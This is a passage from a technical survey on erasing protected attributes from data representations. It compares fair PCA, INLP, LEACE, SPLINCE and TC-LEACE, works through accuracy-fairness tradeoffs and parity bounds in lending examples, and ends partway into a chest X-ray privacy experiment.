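With a penalised logistic regression, the dial worked well. On Adult and on a bank marketing dataset, it gave about the same choice of accuracy and parity as the "reductions" method of Agarwal and colleagues (2018), which retrains a classifier repeatedly with different penalties for its errors. Fair PCA took 0.04 seconds on average, including training the classifier, and the reductions method took 4.6. In this experiment fair PCA kept all d − 1 available dimensions, so the result is evidence for mean projection with a dial and says little about compression. (Fitting the projection only on people with a positive outcome aims it at equal opportunity instead.)

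### Differences in spread and shape

A variant of the algorithm also brings the groups' covariances closer together. Exact equality is sometimes impossible, so the variant settles for an approximation.

1. Inside the nullspace from step 2 above, take the difference between the two groups' covariance matrices and compute its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the difference between the groups' variances along that direction.
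2. Keep the l directions with the eigenvalues closest to zero, where l is at least k.
3. Run ordinary PCA within those l directions.

A smaller l makes the groups more alike but discards more variance. At l = d − 1, the variant is the same as plain fair PCA. In the earlier example of two normally distributed groups in ten dimensions, the groups were still visibly different after plain fair PCA but overlapped after the variant with l = 5.

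Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, propose deleting the mean difference and a chosen number of directions in which the groups' second moments (averages of squares and products) differ most. They present this as an alternative that always has a solution, but in practice it is nearly the same as the variant of Kleindessner and colleagues. On a version of Adult with 102 features, deleting 15 or 50 such directions gave almost exactly the same accuracy as that variant with l set to 85% or 50% of the features, which also discards 15 or 50 directions.

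The kernel version handles non-linear differences more generally. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two people are, and it implicitly places them in a much larger space of non-linear features. The algorithm applies the nullspace step and then PCA in that space, using only the table of similarities between every pair of people. It shares a weakness with other methods that erase linearly in an enlarged space: it equalises only the means of the new features. It is also slow, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of people. Lee and colleagues abandoned an attempt to run it on 31,655 people, for whom the table has a billion entries.

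### How the versions compare

Kleindessner and colleagues compared the methods in 2023 on 2,261 records from the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows results after reducing the data to ten dimensions, averaged over ten random splits. The parity gap is the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. Both classifiers are support vector machines, one linear and one with a kernel.

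| Method | Variance kept | Linear: accuracy | Linear: parity gap | Kernel: accuracy | Kernel: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 21.8% | 82.7% | 0.18 | 93.6% | 0.16 |
| Semidefinite programme | 15.5% | 77.7% | 0.03 | 91.7% | 0.13 |
| MMD, looser setting | 18.9% | 80.5% | 0.03 | 93.1% | 0.15 |
| MMD, stricter setting | 12.4% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 83.6% | 0.05 |
| INLP | 10.8% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 89.0% | 0.10 |
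| Fair PCA | 19.6% | 81.3% | 0.04 | 93.4% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA, covariance variant (l = 50%) | 12.8% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 86.9% | 0.09 |
| Fair kernel PCA | – | 78.3% | 0.02 | 79.9% | 0.04 |

For the linear classifier, fair PCA closed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, the smallest drop of any method. The perfect parity scores mean little because 75.1% of people in these data have a low income, and a classifier with that accuracy and no gap is almost certainly predicting a low income for everyone.

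The accuracies in the kernel columns are too high to believe, which casts doubt on the apparent finding that fair PCA achieves nothing against a non-linear classifier. On German Credit, this classifier was 99.9% accurate after ordinary PCA, while the methods in the earlier comparison by He and colleagues reached at most 78%. The code, which Kleindessner and colleagues took from the MMD paper, probably scored the classifier on people it had been trained on. A classifier that has memorised the outcomes reproduces the real difference in outcomes between the groups, whichever projection was applied first. This is consistent with the German Credit results, where the gap was 0.11 or 0.12 for every method except the kernel version.

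The later comparison by Lee and colleagues is more informative about non-linear classifiers. They used 31,655 training records from Adult but kept only two dimensions. A kernel support vector machine was 82.4% accurate after ordinary PCA, with a parity gap of 0.19. Fair PCA reduced the gap to 0.07 at an accuracy of 80.6%. The MMD method reduced it to 0.05 at 80.3%, or to 0.02 at 79.4% with a stricter setting. Matching whole distributions therefore improved parity somewhat, with a further loss of about a point of accuracy. The covariance variant, INLP and R-LACE were all about 75.5% accurate with no gap, which is close to the accuracy of making the same prediction for everyone. The semidefinite programme ran out of memory.

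The methods differ more clearly in speed. On synthetic data with 100 features and five dimensions to keep, Kleindessner and colleagues measured over 2,000 seconds for the semidefinite programme, about 20 for R-LACE, 1.3 for the MMD method and 0.8 for INLP. With 800 features, R-LACE took 260 seconds, the MMD method 43 and INLP 1,270, while the three new algorithms each took half a second or less. The MMD method also slows sharply as it keeps more dimensions, taking about 290 seconds to keep 50 of 100.

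### Very large data

Fair PCA is fast enough to run directly on images. Kleindessner and colleagues applied it to 6,400-pixel grayscale versions of CelebA photographs to hide whether the person wears glasses. The projection added something like glasses to the faces, which made it hard to tell who had originally worn them. The method failed to hide hats and baldness. After the projection, every face they examined still clearly had hair and no hat. They suspect that hats are too varied for the method.

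At the original resolution of 38,804 pixels, the covariance matrix for a single colour would have 1.5 billion entries. Lee and colleagues avoid storing it by reading the photographs in batches. A first pass estimates the directions to delete. A second pass starts from k random directions and repeatedly multiplies them by each batch's covariance, without computing that matrix explicitly. It removes the deleted directions after each multiplication, so the k directions gradually move toward those with the most remaining variance. With k = 1,000, this ran on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Lee and colleagues also prove how many records the method needs to come close to the best fair solution. Part of that number is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the data, so a group that makes up 1% of the records can require up to ten times as many as one that makes up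 10%.

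## What the removal costs in predictive accuracy

Every eraser that achieves linear guardedness must delete the direction along which the group means differ. If that direction also helps to predict the outcome, a model trained on the remaining data will be less accurate. Fair PCA reduced the linear classifier's accuracy on Adult by only 1.4 percentage points, but the loss can be far larger, depending mainly on how strongly the protected attribute is associated with the outcome.

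### Where the loss comes from

With two groups, the covariance between the features and the outcome y is the sum of two parts:

Cov(x, y) = (average covariance within the groups) + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)δ.

Here q is the share of people in group 1, δ is the difference between the group means, and r₁ and r₀ are the groups' base rates (the share of each group with a positive outcome). The first part measures how the features relate to the outcome within each group. The second part lies along the direction that the projection deletes, and it grows with the gap between the base rates.

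Suppose half of a lender's applicants are men, half are women, and half of all applicants will repay. The lender records a shopping score, which averages 2 units higher for men than for women, and a payment record, which averages 2 units higher for people who will repay than for people who will not. Each feature also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the accuracy of the best linear classifier of repayment as the difference between men's and women's repayment rates grows. The angle is measured between the features' covariance with sex and their covariance with repayment.

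| Men who will repay | Women who will repay | Angle | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90° | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 60% | 40% | 67° | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| 75% | 25% | 37° | 85.7% | 73.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 13° | 88.7% | 59.8% |

Little of this loss comes from losing the shopping score as a proxy. In the third row, a classifier that used only the payment record would still be 84.1% accurate. But men have better payment records on average because more of them will repay, so dropping the shopping score would leave the group means unequal. The projection has to cancel that difference too. It leaves only the payment record minus half the shopping score, so men get a penalty unrelated to whether they will repay. The next section explains a formula from He and colleagues' *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that predicts this kind of loss before the removal.

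Ravfogel and colleagues varied the association in real data. They trained a network to classify tweets as happy or sad, using equal numbers in African American English and Standard American English. They varied the share of happy tweets that were in African American English and gave sad tweets the complementary share. After training, they applied INLP to the network's last hidden layer and retrained the final linear layer.

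| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | True positive rate gap before | True positive rate gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The loss in accuracy grew from 1 point to 17 as the association became stronger. Some of this loss probably occurred because INLP deleted more than necessary, since accuracy fell by at most one point with SAL in a similar experiment by Shao and colleagues.

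### A lower bound for equal approval rates

No method can avoid the loss entirely if it has to produce equal rates of positive decisions and the base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |r₁ − r₀|.

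The proof is short.

1. Suppose a share r of a group will repay and the lender approves a share p. If r is larger than p, the lender must refuse at least r − p of the group wrongly. If p is larger, it must approve at least p − r wrongly. The group's error rate is therefore at least |r − p|.
2. Under demographic parity, p is the same for both groups, so the two error rates add up to at least |r₀ − p| + |r₁ − p|.
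3. The distance from r₀ to p plus the distance from p to r₁ is never less than the distance from r₀ to r₁.

For example, suppose 30% of men and 10% of women will repay. Even a lender that knows exactly who will repay makes errors if it has to approve equal shares of each group. If it approves 20% of each, it wrongly refuses 10% of all men and wrongly approves 10% of all women. If it approves 30% of each, it makes no errors about men but wrongly approves 20% of all women. The two error rates add up to 20 points in both cases, and whatever share the lender approves, at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

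The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size, but errors confined to a small group have little effect on overall accuracy. If women make up a tenth of the applicants, approving 30% of each group produces an overall error rate of only 2%, with all the errors among women.

The bound is also a minimum for the total error, not an estimate of the extra error. A lender whose model is already wrong about 15% of each group has a total error of 30 points, so the bound does not show that parity would increase this lender's error. A method can also lose much more accuracy than the bound requires. In the experiment with tweets, a share of 70% means that the two groups' base rates differ by 40 points. If the test tweets had the same mix, a classifier with exact parity could still have been 80% accurate, but accuracy after INLP was 66%.

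Allowing some difference in approval rates weakens the bound by the same amount. If the lender's approval rates may differ by 5 points, the error rates must add up to at least 15 points. With more than two outcomes, the same argument works if we replace the difference in base rates with the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of one group whose outcomes would have to change for the two groups to have the same mix.

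Some other standards of fairness avoid the conflict because they allow a perfect classifier. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) uses the bound to argue for two of them, accuracy parity (equal error rates across groups) and equalized odds.

### Why linear removal can escape the bound

The bound applies to decisions with equal approval rates across groups. Linear guardedness guarantees only equal average scores, so a classifier trained on guarded features may approve groups at very different rates and lose no accuracy.

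A lender facing the same base rates might have a single feature whose value is 7 for the 30% of men who will repay and −3 for all other men. Among women, its value is 9 for the 10% who will repay and −1 for everyone else. The feature averages zero in both groups, so it linearly guards sex. Yet if the lender approves everyone with a positive value, it makes no mistakes and approves 30% of men and 10% of women.

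The bound does apply if the projection gives both groups the same joint distribution of features, as it does when the groups are normally distributed with equal covariance matrices. Any model trained on the projected features, linear or not, then has equal approval rates for the two groups. If the distributions are only nearly the same, the bound holds approximately. In the last row of the table with the shopping score, exact parity would limit accuracy to 60%. After the projection, approval rates were 51% for men and 49% for women, and accuracy was 59.8%.

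If the groups' base rates differ and the model is very accurate, their approval rates must differ too. An analyst who finds that removal barely reduced accuracy should therefore compare the groups' approval rates.

### Why projections with the same kernel cost the same

Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear or logistic regression retrained without a regularization penalty makes the same predictions after mean projection as after LEACE, because both methods remove the same directions from the data.

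Let P and Q be two projections with the same kernel. Since P gives the same result applied twice as applied once, P(x − Px) = 0, so the difference x − Px lies in the kernel of P. It therefore lies in the kernel of Q too, which means that Qx = QPx. Any score w·Qx that a model can compute from the second dataset is then equal to

w·QPx = (Qᵀw)·Px,

which is a score that it can compute from the first dataset with different weights. The same argument works in the other direction. The two datasets offer exactly the same set of scores, so training picks the same best one from either. (This assumes that a best set of scores exists. Logistic regression has none when it can separate the outcomes perfectly, because larger weights always reduce the loss further.)

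For such models, the data and the choice of protected attribute determine the loss of accuracy from linear guardedness, so a smaller change to the features does not mean a smaller loss. To lose less accuracy, an analyst has to remove less group information, for example through the partial removal described earlier, or pursue a goal other than equal group means.

For linear models, the range of the projection matters only when the weights are penalized or frozen. As He and colleagues point out, non-linear models may recover some of the information about the outcome that linear models lose, but this is not guaranteed.

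### Keeping the covariance with the outcome

Holstege and colleagues use the freedom to choose the range in a method called SPLINCE, which they named SPLICE in the first version of their paper. It imposes two conditions on the projection:

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

The first condition is that the projection's kernel contains the features' covariance with the protected attribute, as in every guarded projection. The second is that its range contains the features' covariance with the outcome, so each feature covaries with the outcome exactly as much after the projection as before. Of the projections that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the features least. No projection meets both if the two covariances point in the same direction, because it would have to remove and keep that direction.

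The table below uses the example of the lender with the shopping score to show the benefits and drawbacks of the second condition, with base rates of 75% and 25%. The last column compares the penalty on squared weights for making the same predictions, with LEACE set to 1.

| Method | Covariance of shopping score with repayment | Covariance of payment record with repayment | Average squared change | Relative penalty |
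|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| Mean projection | −0.15 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 1.04 |
| LEACE | −0.09 | 0.33 | 2.34 | 1 |
| SPLINCE | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.44 | 0.37 |

All three methods give the same accuracy, 73.2%, after retraining without a penalty. With a penalty, the model's predictions shrink much less after SPLINCE. In this example, the lender could get the same benefit from LEACE by lowering the penalty, because only one direction remains and the methods differ only in how they scale and place it. In larger datasets, SPLINCE enlarges the outcome's direction relative to the others, an effect that adjusting a single penalty cannot reproduce.

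SPLINCE distorts the applicants' data almost twice as much as LEACE does. It changes the data even more than replacing everyone's features with the average would, which gives a squared change of 4. An experiment with CelebA photographs shows this kind of distortion. It used 10,000 images in which smiling and wearing glasses were strongly associated, and removed information about smiling while preserving information about glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

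SPLINCE did well in frozen language models. The researchers gave three of Meta's Llama models the beginnings of sentences about people in various professions and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They aimed to remove the stereotype from the last layer and keep the factual information. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means the score has no influence.

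| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype about equally well, and slightly reversed it. The facts had much more influence after SPLINCE than after LEACE, and the differences are statistically significant. After SPLINCE, the influence of the facts rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3, so preserving a covariance in the embeddings does not preserve the way a frozen model uses it.

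A second test measured how accurately the models identified which of two people a pronoun referred to. The projection removed information about whether the sentence matched a gender stereotype and kept information about the correct profession. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than SAL and LEACE did in two of the three models, mainly on sentences that contradicted the stereotype.

SPLINCE sometimes fails when applied to a network's middle layers. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when it will beat LEACE, and they chose to preserve covariance because it is intuitively related to accuracy. SPLINCE also needs outcome labels for fitting, which ties the cleaned data to one task. An organisation that wants to clean a dataset once for many uses would have to name the outcomes in advance.

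### Results on biographies

Several methods can be compared on a realistic task using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions. After gender was removed, a logistic regression was trained to predict the profession, and the gap in true positive rate between genders was measured and combined across professions.

| Method and text representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
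|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| INLP, summed word embeddings | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT, original classifier | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, retrained classifier | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to roughly halve the gap on both kinds of embeddings, but accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points. With word counts, accuracy rose by 2 points. The words whose weights changed most in that model were "ms", "mr", "his" and "her", which are weak clues to a person's profession, so removing their influence may have reduced overfitting.

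Before the projection, the classifier was better at recognising women in professions with many women and men in professions with many men. For BERT, the correlation between this gap and a profession's share of women was 0.88, and INLP reduced it to 0.47. In an earlier study with word embeddings, the correlation was still 0.71 after names and pronouns were deleted from the biographies, so the remaining text contains many other proxies for gender.

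In the *LEACE* experiment, a classifier lost 2 points of accuracy on the projected embeddings, while its gap fell by 58% and the correlation with the share of women dropped from 0.87 to 0.39. The classifier appears to have been trained on the original embeddings, because the paper reports the effect of refitting separately. Refitting recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but almost doubled the gap, from 0.084 to 0.158, leaving it only 20% below its original value.

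The rebound is consistent with the theorem on linear guardedness. The projection equalises the average embeddings of all men and all women, but the true positive rate gap compares men and women who share a profession, and male and female nurses, for example, can still have different average embeddings. The original classifier had learned to use gender through the direction that LEACE deleted, and its other weights were fitted with that direction available. The retrained classifier could rely on other features that predicted the profession, some of which were evidently more typical of one gender within a profession. It could also use the step that picks the highest of 28 scores, which can reveal group differences even when all the average scores are equal.

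Anyone who cleans data before training a new model should therefore expect a figure closer to 0.158 than to 0.084. The lower figure is relevant to an organisation that applies the projection to the inputs of an existing classifier. The theorem on kernels implies that replacing LEACE with mean projection or SPLINCE would not prevent the rebound if the new classifier is trained without a penalty.

INLP's procedure includes retraining the classifier, so its results should be compared with LEACE's last row. On BERT, INLP left a much smaller gap than LEACE (0.095 compared with 0.158) but lost far more accuracy (5.7 points compared with 1.2). Two differences probably explain this. INLP ran for 300 rounds, so it removed much more from the data. Each round's gender classifier also used biographies from only one profession, which targets the within-profession differences that the gap measures.

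Holstege and colleagues tested their method on the same dataset while varying the association between gender and profession. They measured overall accuracy and accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where the model did worst. The second measure is low when a model relies on the association. As the association grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed SAL and LEACE on both measures. For a retrained linear model, this advantage can arise only through a penalty on the weights, so it may be smaller if an analyst tunes the penalty separately for each method.

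### Would another kind of intervention lose less?

The most serious objection to changing the features is that adjusting a finished model may achieve the same fairness with less loss of accuracy. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2024) trained and evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets. They found that no other method they could evaluate gave a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates than adjusting a trained model's decisions separately for each group. They argue that earlier comparisons were often misleading because the methods started from different underlying models or reached different levels of fairness. The comparison of INLP and LEACE above has both problems.

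Adjusting decisions can work better than projection, as in the example of the lender with the shopping score. With base rates of 75% and 25%, the projection gave 73.2% accuracy and a gap of 5.4 points in approval rates. If the lender instead left the payment record unchanged and set the threshold about one unit higher for men than for women, accuracy would be 74.5% with the same gap. Subtracting part of the shopping score also lowers men's scores, but it adds that score's random variation to every decision, which separate thresholds avoid.

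This advantage depends on knowing each applicant's sex and being allowed to use it, and US lenders are not allowed to. Group thresholds also don't protect a dataset that an organisation shares. Cruz and Hardt's results cover tabular data, so they don't show how the methods compare on text or image embeddings. When nobody can use the group at the moment of decision, the natural alternatives to projection are methods that constrain training. The evidence from that comparison is more favourable to projection, since fair PCA with an adjustable accuracy setting did about as well as repeated retraining in experiments by Kleindessner and colleagues.

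### When the labels are biased

All these figures measure accuracy against the recorded outcomes. If the records are unfair to one group, a model that reproduces the unfairness scores as more accurate, so the figures overstate the accuracy lost by removing group information.

Suppose an employer has equal numbers of men and women, and 30% of each group are good at their jobs. Past managers gave good ratings to all of the good men but only a third of the good women, so 30% of men and 10% of women have good ratings. Two models are trained on features that identify exactly who is good, but only the first model's features also reveal sex.

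The first model learns that most good women have poor ratings, so it predicts a poor rating for every woman. The second model cannot separate good women from good men, and two thirds of all good staff have good ratings, so it predicts a good rating for all of them.

| Features | Accuracy against the ratings | Accuracy against actual ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal sex | 95% | 85% |
| Do not reveal sex | 90% | 100% |

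Removing sex from the data lowers measured accuracy by 5 points but raises true accuracy by 15. Zhao and Gordon's bound still holds for accuracy measured against the ratings. The second model's predictions disagree with the ratings of 20% of women and no men, which is the minimum disagreement the bound allows when the recorded base rates are 30% and 10%. Because the true base rates are equal, parity does not reduce true accuracy.

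The benefit depends on what share of the good staff are women. If women made up more than three quarters of the good staff, most good staff would have poor ratings, and the second model would reject everyone. SPLINCE could also do harm here, because it preserves the features' covariance with the recorded ratings, including the part that comes from the managers' prejudice.

Real features never predict ability exactly, but the argument fits the simulation by Ceccon and colleagues, in which flipped labels did more damage when the proxies were stronger.

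Recorded data alone can't show whether a gap in base rates is real. There is more reason to doubt a gap in ratings or arrests, which depend on other people's decisions, than one in loan repayments, where approving someone who then defaults costs the lender money whatever caused the default. An employer that suspects its ratings could ask several assessors to judge a random sample of work without knowing who did it, then test both models against those judgements.

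## Equalising groups overall or within each outcome

The erasers described so far make groups look alike on average across everyone in the data, which corresponds to demographic parity. The alternative, which corresponds to equalized odds, is to make groups look alike among people with the same outcome, so that men who will repay a loan resemble women who will repay, and likewise for those who will default. If the groups' base rates differ, the analyst has to choose between these targets because no useful set of features can meet both.

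In one version of the example of the lender with the shopping score and the payment record, 75% of men and 25% of women will repay. Equalising the groups overall leaves only the payment record minus half the shopping score. Equalising them within each outcome removes only the shopping score, because men and women with the same outcome already have the same average payment record. The table shows the best linear classifier's decisions in each case.

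| | Groups equal overall | Groups equal within each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Men who will repay: approved | 67% | 84% |
| Women who will repay: approved | 91% | 84% |
| Men who will default: approved | 9% | 16% |
| Women who will default: approved | 33% | 16% |
| All men: approved | 53% | 67% |
| All women: approved | 47% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 84% |

Equalising overall brings the approval rates of men and women close together, but the lender then refuses a third of the men who will repay and 9% of the women who will. After equalising within each outcome, the lender treats equally creditworthy men and women alike but approves twice as many men as women.

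### Why useful features cannot meet both targets

The conflict is easiest to see in decisions. If a lender satisfies equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR). A group with base rate r then has an approval rate of r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR, so the approval rates of the two groups differ by

(r₁ − r₀)(TPR − FPR).

If a lender has the same true and false positive rates in two groups, it approves the same share of each only if their base rates are equal or if it approves people who will default at the same rate as people who will repay. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of a bank where a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay their mortgages on time. If the bank approves 70% of those who will repay and 30%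 of those who will not, it approves 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. To approve 30% of each group while still approving 70% of those who will repay, it would have to approve 10% of the experienced workers who will not repay and 26% of the young ones.

Haijun He and colleagues (not the He and colleagues who developed residualisation) proved a version for features in November 2026. If the protected attribute and the outcome are associated, features that keep a linear signal for the outcome cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each outcome.

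The proof uses the law of total covariance. The previous section used this law to split a covariance by group, and here it splits one by outcome. Let s be the share of people with a positive outcome. Among people with a positive outcome, let c₁ be the covariance between the features and the protected attribute, m₁ the average features and h₁ the share who belong to group 1. Let c₀, m₀ and h₀ be the same quantities among people with a negative outcome. Then

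Cov(x, z) = s c₁ + (1 − s) c₀ + s(1 − s)(h₁ − h₀)(m₁ − m₀).

The first two terms measure how the groups differ among people with the same outcome. The last term arises because one group has more positive outcomes than the other and the features predict the outcome.

Overall guardedness requires the whole sum to be zero, and guardedness within each outcome requires c₁ and c₀ to be zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. But h₁ and h₀ differ when the attribute and the outcome are associated, and m₁ and m₀ differ when the features keep a linear signal for the outcome. When both pairs differ, the last term is not zero, so the two kinds of guardedness cannot hold together.

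In the lender's example, the payment record minus half the shopping score averages 1 for men and 2 for women among people who will repay. Among those who will default, it averages −1 for men and 0 for women. Men therefore score one unit lower on average than women with the same outcome, which makes c₁ and c₀ both −0.1875. The last term is +0.1875, so the sum is zero. Men's higher repayment rate no longer shows in the overall averages because the one-unit penalty offsets it.

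Using a different projection that also equalises groups overall does not remove group differences within outcomes. SPLINCE, for instance, must leave such differences because it preserves the features' covariance with the outcome. Nonlinear erasers have the same limitation. Haijun He and colleagues also prove that if the features are completely independent of an attribute associated with the outcome but still contain any information about the outcome, they must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same outcome.

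When the attribute and the outcome are not associated, the two targets are compatible, but equalising groups overall does not guarantee that they are equal within each outcome. Suppose a feature is 1 for men who will repay and women who will default, and 0 for everyone else, and all four combinations of sex and outcome are equally common. The feature alone reveals nothing about sex, but the feature and the outcome together determine it exactly.

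### Predicting the loss before erasing

The penalty for one group also explains which predictions get worse after overall erasure. The AUROC for predicting repayment compares pairs of people, one who will repay and one who will default. A penalty that applies to all men does not affect pairs of two men or two women, but it does affect pairs of one man and one woman.

Suppose the AUROC within each group is 0.90, and men's repayment rate is 50 percentage points higher than women's. If scores are normally distributed with the same variance in all four combinations of group and outcome, people who will repay score on average 1.81 standard deviations higher than people in the same group who will default. Without a penalty, men's overall average would be 0.5 × 1.81 = 0.91 standard deviations higher than women's, because a larger share of men will repay. Linear guardedness requires equal overall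 averages, so men's scores must fall by 0.91 standard deviations relative to women's.

A man who will repay is then only 0.91 standard deviations above a woman who will default, instead of 1.81. The AUROC for these pairs, which follow the association, is 0.74. A woman who will repay is 2.72 standard deviations above a man who will default, and the AUROC for these reverse pairs is 0.97. In general, if A is the AUROC within each group and β is the difference between the groups' base rates, the two values are

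Φ((1 − β) Φ⁻¹(A)) and Φ((1 + β) Φ⁻¹(A)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The gain on reverse pairs does not offset the loss on pairs that follow the association, because reverse pairs are always less common. With equal numbers of men and women and repayment rates of 75% and 25%, 56% of all pairs follow the association and 6% are reverse pairs. The overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81.

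An analyst can make this prediction from the raw features by training a linear classifier, measuring its AUROC within each group and looking up the base rates. Haijun He and colleagues tested it on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, using one attribute in each pair as the outcome and the other as the protected attribute. They repeated the test with embeddings from four image models. The loss from pairs across groups averaged 0.011 to 0.014 in AUROC, and the prediction was off by about 0.003 on average. An estimate based only on the strength of the association was off by 0.014, about as much as the loss itself.

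The formula assumes that erasure does not change the AUROC within each group, and that the group averages remain equal on new data. The second assumption often fails when the data have few people and many dimensions, and the formula then overestimates the loss. It also greatly overestimates the loss for nonlinear classifiers.

### Earlier ways to erase within outcomes

Researchers were trying to remove group differences within each outcome before anyone proved the theorem. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that embeddings could be guarded for gender across all the biographies yet still reveal gender among nurses, so they trained each round of INLP on a single profession. Over many rounds, this pushes the embeddings toward guardedness within every profession.

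The experiment with tweets used the same refinement. Guardedness within outcomes does not require a penalty for either group, so the theorem does not explain the large loss of accuracy in that experiment. The more likely cause is that INLP made unnecessary deletions.

Fair PCA has a simpler variant for equal opportunity, which concerns only people with a positive outcome. Kleindessner and colleagues fit the procedure on those people alone. In the lender's case, it would find the difference between men and women who will repay, remove that direction and run PCA on what remains. The lender would then apply the resulting map to every applicant. On the Adult and bank marketing datasets, a logistic regression trained on these features achieved about the same trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity as the much slower "reductions" method. The variant does not address group differences among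 people with a negative outcome, so false positive rates can still differ.

In *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) correct a model's predictions instead of its features. They divide the odds the model gives each person by the odds for that person's group. Suppose the model gives a man a 90% chance of repaying (odds of 9 to 1), and 75% of men repay (odds of 3 to 1). Dividing gives odds of 3 to 1. If half of all applicants repay, no further adjustment is needed, and his corrected chance is 75%. If 25% of women repay, a woman with a predicted chance of 75% ends up with 90%.

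Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected predictions satisfy equalized odds if the features consist of the group and other information that is independent of the group among people with the same outcome. Real data rarely meet this condition exactly. On Adult, the correction lowered a measure of the violation of equalized odds from 0.20 to 0.12 and accuracy from 84.5% to 81.6%. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, the violation fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and accuracy from 76.0% to 75.4%. The correction works with any trained model, linear or not, and needs no retraining, but it requires knowing each new person's group.

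### Task-conditional LEACE

Haijun He and colleagues adapted LEACE to the second target with TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which follows the same three steps but deletes different directions. It computes the covariance between the features and the protected attribute separately for people with a positive outcome (c₁) and people with a negative outcome (c₀), then whitens both vectors and deletes the resulting directions. The whitening still uses the mean and covariance matrix computed over everyone.

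For two groups, ordinary LEACE deletes a single direction, the sum of all three terms in the equation above. TC-LEACE deletes the first two terms separately and does not delete the third. It removes at most two dimensions, or one if c₁ and c₀ lie along the same line, as they do for the lender. Of all linear maps (with an added constant) that make the groups' averages equal within both outcomes, it changes the features least.

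To fit the projection, the analyst needs data on people whose group and outcome are both known. The result is a single fixed map, so the analyst can apply it to new people without knowing either. This is an advantage over fitting a separate projection for each outcome, where the analyst must know or guess a new person's outcome to choose a projection. Haijun He and colleagues consider only two outcomes, but the same construction would work for more. For the 28 professions in Bias in Bios, it would delete at most 28 directions, whereas INLP uses 300 rounds.

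After TC-LEACE, the features still covary with the protected attribute overall:

Cov(x′, z) = (h₁ − h₀) Cov(x′, y).

This is the covariance that remains when the features predict the group only by predicting the outcome. A probe trained on people with all outcomes will therefore predict the group better than chance, as intended.

As with ordinary LEACE, the guarantee covers only averages in the fitting data, so it does not ensure equalized odds. In the lender's example, the true positive rates are exactly equal only because the scores of men and women with the same outcome have identical normal distributions.

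### The chest X-ray experiment

The main test of TC-LEACE concerned medical privacy. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings of X-rays instead of the images. Suppose a hospital shares them so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air. The hospital wants to hide which patients had a tube, because that reveals their treatment history. The outcome y is whether a patient has pneumothorax, and the protected attribute z is whether the patient had a tube.

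Haijun He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 showed pneumothorax, 1,423 showed a tube, and 1,253 showed both. So 88% of the images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one, a difference of 77 percentage points. Someone who knows only the diagnoses can therefore predict, with an AUROC of 0.886, which images show a tube. No eraser can prevent this if the hospital shares the diagnoses, so the useful question is how much the embeddings improve the prediction.

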